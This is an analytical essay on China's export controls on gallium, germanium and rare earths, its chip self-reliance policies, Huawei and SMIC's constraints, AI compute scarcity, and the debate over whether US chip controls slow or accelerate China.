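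Arcesati and Gunter note in *China’s multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk* that Beijing could also drive a new producer out of business by loosening its licences for a while and letting cheap Chinese exports return. They were writing about rare earths, but the argument applies at least as well to gallium, where China's share is larger. This risk is the main reason why high prices have not been enough to attract private investors, and why Arcesati and Gunter want governments to subsidise producers or guarantee them a minimum price.

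### From an unannounced ban to an open one

If Beijing meant the licences to deter further chip controls, they failed. Washington tightened its rules on 17 October 2023, and three days later China required export licences for graphite, the main material in battery anodes. It did the same in August 2024 for antimony, which is used in munitions and electronics. The United States announced its next package of controls on 2 December 2024, and China responded within a day.

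China's notice of 3 December 2024 prohibited exports of any dual-use goods to the American military or for military purposes. It also ruled out, "in principle", sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. Customs records had shown no sales of gallium or germanium to the United States since August 2023, so the notice made an existing halt official. It also introduced a ban on companies in third countries passing the goods on to American buyers.

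### Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage

In February 2025 China began requiring export licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals on the day new American tariffs took effect. On 4 April, after President Trump's much larger "Liberation Day" tariffs, it added seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and carmakers, wind-turbine builders and arms companies need the strong magnets made with some of them. China refines 91 percent of the world's rare earths and makes 93 percent of the most common type of these magnets, according to Wachtmeister.

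Within weeks, the restrictions cut Chinese magnet exports, which fell by 73 percent in May. In June, European car suppliers reported production lines shutting down. Arcesati and Gunter found that officials then approved enough exports to keep factories running but not enough for customers to build stocks, while Western arms makers had more trouble getting licences. Magnet exports had recovered by July and August.

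Meanwhile, Washington had made concessions. It lifted a short-lived ban on selling chip design software to China on 3 July, days after the two governments agreed to speed up rare-earth licences, and it loosened its restrictions on Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. Arcesati and Gunter say the rare-earth controls played a critical role in getting the United States to negotiate. Chinese tariffs of 125 percent were also hurting American exporters, so the controls alone do not explain the concessions. The rare-earth controls caused a magnet shortage that threatened car plants within two months, whereas American gallium users needed little of the metal and had other suppliers. The pressure was less effective on the EU, which kept its tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

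On 9 October 2025 Beijing announced much broader controls, which added five rare earths and closely followed the American model. Goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, and Chinese citizens would need permission to work on rare-earth projects overseas. In MERICS's *What you now need to know about China’s expansion of REE export*, Gunter and Altynay Junusova pointed to special licensing for logic chips of 14 nanometres and below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, and military AI research. Junusova expected Beijing to use the rules to seek relief from American controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. She noted that Beijing had not explained how it would enforce the rules abroad.

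### The truce and the measures of 2026

Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff, but he and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. In November China suspended the October package and the second clause of the December 2024 notice. American companies could again apply for Chinese gallium and germanium. They still needed licences, and the ban on military customers stayed in force.

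Beijing soon used its controls against Japan too. In February 2026 it prohibited dual-use exports to 20 Japanese companies and restricted what foreign companies could sell to them, according to Rhodium Group, an American research firm. The commerce ministry put 20 more Japanese entities, including Subaru, on a watch list. The state newspaper Global Times presented the measures as a response to Japanese "remilitarization", so they were not a direct reply to chip controls. But they gave China practice in applying its rules to foreign sellers, which was the most ambitious part of the package it had suspended for the United States. In April the EU Chamber of Commerce in China warned that China's rare-earth restrictions could damage its reputation as a reliable supplier, as Caixin reported in *Beijing’s Rare Earth Controls Risk Undermining China as a Reliable Supplier* (2026).

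The pauses for the United States were due to end in November 2026. On 9 November, China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A week later, Washington announced its rule on remote access to AI chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

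Beijing could easily have carried out that threat by letting the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban end on 27 November, as scheduled. Instead, China extended the suspension, and the new period runs from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The decision came on 24 November, the week after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Now Finance's Chinese-language report *中國延長對美出口關鍵礦產禁令暫停期*.

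Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, sees the extension as a longer pause in the restrictions on the United States, not the end of China's licensing system. *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News, 2026), which quotes her, also reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January. If the two governments fail to renew it, the wider rare-earth controls could return at once, and the ban on gallium and germanium could return 17 days later. On 25 November, the day after China announced the extension, the US government set out plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

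## China's drive to make its own chips and the supply of computing power for AI

Beijing can put pressure on Washington by requiring licences to export gallium and rare earths, but this doesn't supply Chinese factories with the machines they lack. To get those machines, Beijing relies on industrial policy, the subject Brown has written about most.

### Brown on how Beijing directs industry

In February 2022, before the American chip rule, Brown's *China relies on “little giants” and foreign partners* gave China no better than a C for upgrading its factories, measured against the country's own targets. Chinese companies already supplied half of the country's smart-manufacturing equipment, but the most advanced components and software still came from abroad. Output of industrial robots had risen sharply, for example, but Chinese brands' share of their home market had stayed at about a quarter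 for eight years. Officials published no figures for some of the harder goals, such as the share of factory software that came from Chinese companies.

The government hoped that the Little Giants would fill these gaps. It had already certified 4,762 of a planned 10,000, and more than 60 percent of those certified worked on core components, materials or processes. Brown later found that the main benefit of certification was privileged access to public and private finance. In 2022 he doubted that money would be enough, because most of these companies lacked the scale, experience and customer relationships to catch up with established suppliers. He thought cooperating with foreign companies was China's most effective way to acquire technology.

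China's robot makers have since done better than Brown might have expected. According to Mischer's *Made in China 2025*, they had 48 percent of the Chinese market by 2024, though the official target for 2025 was 70 percent. Mischer adds that much of China's progress in robots and high-end machine tools has relied on foreign technology, which fits Brown's view that the technology would come from abroad.

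Brown (2026), in *China's new Five-Year Plan will embrace industry*, explains that Chinese households pay for this industrial drive. Banks offer savers artificially low interest rates so that companies can borrow cheaply, and weak labour rights hold down the wages of low-skilled workers. Since 2005 household consumption has averaged 38 percent of China's economy, compared with 57 percent worldwide. The leadership expects investment in high-tech industry to raise productivity first and living standards later. Brown calls this a risky bet, arguing that the pursuit of self-reliance has added to corporate and government debt without raising productivity, and that even successful industries such as electric cars have ended up in price wars that destroy profits.

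The plan China adopted in March confirmed the direction he had predicted. In *Domestic Obstacles, Global Opportunities*, Mischer and Brown (2026) list economic security and autonomous supply chains among its main priorities, but doubt that the state can afford everything it wants. The 2026 budget deficit is a record 5.89 trillion yuan, or 4 percent of GDP, excluding another 5.7 trillion yuan of special bonds. Industrial profits fell from 9.2 trillion yuan in 2021 to 7.2 trillion in 2025, and almost a quarter of industrial companies now lose money. Companies with shrinking profits have less to spend on research, while the government is becoming less able to subsidise it.

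Mischer and Brown's only remark about the chip supply chain is that China still has access to many foreign technologies it needs, such as high-purity silicon and chip design software. They count this access among the conditions that favour Beijing.

Brown has not applied his analysis to the export controls, but it suggests they should hurt most in the machines and materials used in advanced chip factories. Chinese industrial policy has worked well when companies could get the basic technology and needed money and customers to expand. It has worked less well for core components, of which these machines and materials are an extreme case. The controls also cut off much of the foreign cooperation that he considered the most effective remedy.

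### Finding money and customers for Chinese chips

Beijing funds its chip industry mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. MERICS puts the fund's total since 2014 at more than 686 billion yuan (87.5 billion euros), on top of local government support and private investment. State-owned investors put 44.3 billion euros into the third phase in May 2024, about half of that total. Such funds usually pay out over several years, so the figure is a better guide to Beijing's intentions than to what companies have already spent.

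Local governments add their own funds. Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, started a 5 billion yuan fund for chip startups and suppliers in October 2025. Local funding is less secure elsewhere. According to Mischer and Brown, local governments account for more than 90 percent of spending on industry in the main public budget, many of them are short of cash, and they tend to duplicate one another's projects. The Big Fund probably protects the largest chip companies from these cash shortages, but smaller suppliers that depend on a city or province have less protection.

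Factories also prefer machines they know, a problem that money does not solve. A chipmaker that tries an untested tool risks ruining its output, and a toolmaker without customers cannot find and correct the faults in its tools. MERICS's *China's competition-based research model + Tax benefits for chips and machinery*, the October 2023 newsletter that Brown co-wrote, described two policies to counter this preference among buyers of other kinds of equipment. Since 2019 the state has subsidised insurance for companies that buy new Chinese machines. In 2023 it also told state-owned companies not to exclude new suppliers by asking bidders for their market share or track record. The insurance had mixed results, and in many sectors Chinese companies still chose imports for their proven reliability.

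China strengthened its public purchasing rules in January 2026. MERICS's *New industry workplans + "Made in China" + Energy storage*, by Mischer, Brown and Esther Goreichy, explains that officials now take 20 percent off the price of domestic products when they compare bids. If a foreign supplier offers servers for 100 million yuan, a Chinese supplier can win with any bid below 125 million, because officials count 125 million as 100 million. Chinese government purchases totaled 3.38 trillion yuan (about 477 billion dollars) in 2024.

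The rule covers products in general, and its effect on AI chips is still unclear. To qualify, a product must be substantially made in China, but regulators have until 2031 to decide what share of its cost must come from Chinese parts. Until they do, a server assembled in China around an Nvidia processor might qualify, unless officials class it as a strategic product, whose key components must also be Chinese. The rule doesn't bind private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which are among the most important customers for AI chips.

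Wendy Chang's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, published by MERICS in December 2025, describes a move by Beijing to systematically direct companies to "use domestic". Data centres receive energy subsidies for using Chinese chips, which consume more electricity for the same work. Policymakers want Chinese companies to take over the demand for processors such as Nvidia's H20. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, has announced models adapted to domestic chips. The shift was fast; as recently as March 2025, Antonia Hmaidi had written for MERICS that Nvidia still dominated the Chinese market despite Huawei's progress.

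Chang calls the policy "a giant bet that domestic technology could compete", and AI developers carry much of the risk. When a ministry makes a car factory buy a Chinese robot, the factory may lose some efficiency. An AI company that has to switch processors must also rewrite and test much of its software, and may train a weaker model in the meantime.

### Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers

Huawei designs the Ascend processors that have become the standard Chinese AI chips. MERICS reports that Huawei also holds stakes in 97 companies through its investment arm, Hubble. The company often conceals its role in the supply chain, sometimes by working under another company's name, which makes it harder for foreign governments to judge China's progress. Cambricon, a smaller designer, has reported deals with Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance. The startup Zhonghao Xinying has modelled a chip on Google's tensor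 processing unit, which is less flexible than a GPU but does AI calculations more efficiently.

These companies compete for customers, but they all depend on SMIC to make their chips, as Chang points out. A new designer therefore adds little to the national supply, and if Cambricon wins more of SMIC's advanced production, Huawei gets less. Brown's work on the Little Giants describes a state that spreads its support over many companies so that a few may succeed. This approach makes sense for designers and suppliers, but it can do little about a shortage at SMIC, at least until new plants open or another manufacturer catches up.

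Equipment limits SMIC, which has to use multiple patterning instead of EUV. MERICS estimates that SMIC is roughly five years behind TSMC, based on when each company reached the 7-nanometre generation. TSMC has since gone through several more rounds of improvement.

Chinese toolmakers are trying to replace the machines that SMIC can no longer be sure of buying. In September 2025 SMIC began testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup, designed to make 7-nanometre chips through multiple patterning. If it works, the machine would reduce China's dependence on ASML's DUV models and make the Dutch licensing requirements less effective, but it would not print as finely as an EUV machine. MERICS cautions that years can pass between first tests and volume production.

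Materials are another weak point. According to Mischer, Chinese companies held only 10 percent of their home market in 2023 for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes on the circuit pattern during printing. They have made more progress in silicon wafers, the discs on which factories build chips. Eswin, a supplier in Xi'an, has raised money on the stock market for a new wafer plant. But an advanced factory needs every tool and material to work to a high standard, so better wafers cannot make up for poor photoresist.

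### From scarce chips to scarce compute

The supply of compute depends on how many wafers SMIC can process, how many working chips it gets from each wafer and how much work each chip can do. Chinese producers are at a disadvantage in all three, and the disadvantages compound because total compute is the product of the three.

A modest gap in quality can become a large gap in the number of discs a country needs, as two Nvidia chips mentioned earlier, the H100 and the older A100, illustrate. By the performance measure in the US rules, a developer would need almost 3,200 A100-class chips to match the raw speed of 1,000 H100s. If a Chinese factory made chips with the A100's speed and about the H100's size, and got half as many working chips from each disc as TSMC does, it would have to process more than six discs to match the raw speed of the H100s from one TSMC disc. The halved yield is an assumption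 made for this example.

A shortage of memory can further reduce the supply of computing power. The US restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and Chinese companies do not yet make enough of their own. Chang reports that they are considering using large quantities of DDR5, a cheaper type of memory that they can produce but that delivers data more slowly. The slower speed is an especially serious problem when a model answers users, because the chip has to reread much of the model for each new piece of text.

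Huawei connects more of its weaker chips together, which can work well for training because thousands of processors can share the calculations. But the processors must constantly exchange results, and a larger cluster uses more of its time and electricity to do so. Chang expects Chinese output of AI chips to remain constrained in the near future, but she gives no figures for output or demand, so the size of the shortage is uncertain.

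An AI company with too little compute can still train a large model by running its chips for longer, but this leaves less capacity for experiments, and each failed attempt wastes more time. Serving a model to users is harder to postpone, since every question needs computing power when the user asks it. The company may have to limit access, offer a smaller model or charge more.

Beijing's plans will increase demand for computing power. According to Mischer and Brown, the new Five-Year Plan gives digital technology and AI higher priority than the last one did, including in traditional industries such as steel and textiles. If thousands of factories adopt AI, they will need computing power every day. Mischer and Brown do not discuss where it would come from, but industrial policy appears to be raising demand for AI chips faster than it can raise supply.

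Developers can ease the shortage with better software. In March 2025 the financial technology company Ant Group said it had found ways to train models on Chinese chips, including Huawei's, for 20 percent less than on Nvidia's. This result doesn't show how many Chinese chips a company can buy. MERICS thought the H200 sales Washington approved in January 2026 could relieve the shortage in the short term, but they brought little relief because Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip to China.

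### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues that the controls on chipmaking equipment slow China down and that Washington should tighten them. Charles Wessner and others at CSIS argue that controls only delay China and speed up its move to self-reliance. Both sides accept that the controls delay China, but they disagree about how valuable the delay is and what drawbacks come with it.

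The best evidence for McGuire's position is that Chinese companies have expanded quickly in ordinary memory, where they could get foreign machines, while advanced AI chips, which need the most restricted machines, remain scarce. In MERICS's *China is poised to gain as global memory makers pivot* (June 2026), Hmaidi reports that CXMT has become the world's fourth-largest maker of short-term memory, with 5 percent of the market in 2025. Four years earlier, China's share of the memory market was 0.6 percent. YMTC, which makes long-term memory, announced two more factories in April and expects to more than double its capacity by 2027. Both companies mainly make mature products, for which they could buy much of their equipment abroad.

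The comparison does not isolate the effect of export controls, because advanced chips are harder to make than ordinary memory and Chinese companies would probably lag in them anyway. Hmaidi also gives a reason to doubt that the two markets will stay separate. American and South Korean memory makers are moving production to high-margin AI products, which leaves the market for cheaper chips to CXMT and YMTC while prices are soaring. She warns that Chinese companies can use the experience they gain in such markets to move up to more advanced products. CXMT has already signalled that it wants to make high-bandwidth memory.

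Wessner's side can cite changes in Chinese policy and in the behaviour of Chinese buyers. Mischer writes that the trade war and the restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, another telecoms company, led China to adopt a "whole-of-nation" effort for self-reliance after 2018. But Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls, having launched the Big Fund in 2014 and Made in China 2025, its plan for ten high-tech industries, in 2015. The controls had more effect on customers. Chinese companies that used to prefer foreign products for their reliability now have a strong reason to help domestic suppliers improve, because Washington could cut off the foreign products at any time.

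Looser controls would not necessarily reverse the change. Beijing was pressing companies to replace the H20 in late 2025, months after Washington eased restrictions on it. Supporters of tight controls can take this as proof that sales will not keep China dependent on Nvidia. Their opponents can answer that Chinese buyers no longer trust American supply because it has already been cut off once. Both explanations are plausible, and under either, Washington would gain less from selling chips now than it might have before 2022.

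China has fewer substitutes for chipmaking machines. Bonnet and colleagues measured a large rise in equipment exports from Europe and Japan, which means that much of China's expansion still relied on foreign machines. Tighter controls could therefore slow it considerably in the next few years, but they would also give SMIC more reason to accept imperfect Chinese tools and help their makers improve them. If Yuliangsheng and its competitors need ten years to catch up, the United States and its allies gain a long period of superior compute while AI is advancing quickly, but if they need only three, ASML and the American toolmakers may lose their largest growth market for a short advantage. SMIC's tests do not show which timeline is closer to the truth.

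Hmaidi argued in 2024 that tightening the controls gradually helped China to work around them, because each partial measure gave Chinese companies notice of what to stockpile and which suppliers to replace. Her criticism of the pace complicates both positions. On this view, a broad and coordinated rule in 2022 might have slowed China more than the series of revisions did. The same rule would achieve less in 2026, since Chinese factories have had four years to prepare.

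Brown has not taken a side in the dispute, but in their July report he and Mischer say they think inconsistent American policy makes it easier for Beijing to keep to its own course. They write that continued access to foreign design software helps China, which suggests that losing it would hurt, at least for a time. The brief American ban on that software in 2025 ended soon after the agreement on rare-earth licences, so Beijing's control of rare earths may be protecting its chip designers' access to some of the foreign technology they still need.
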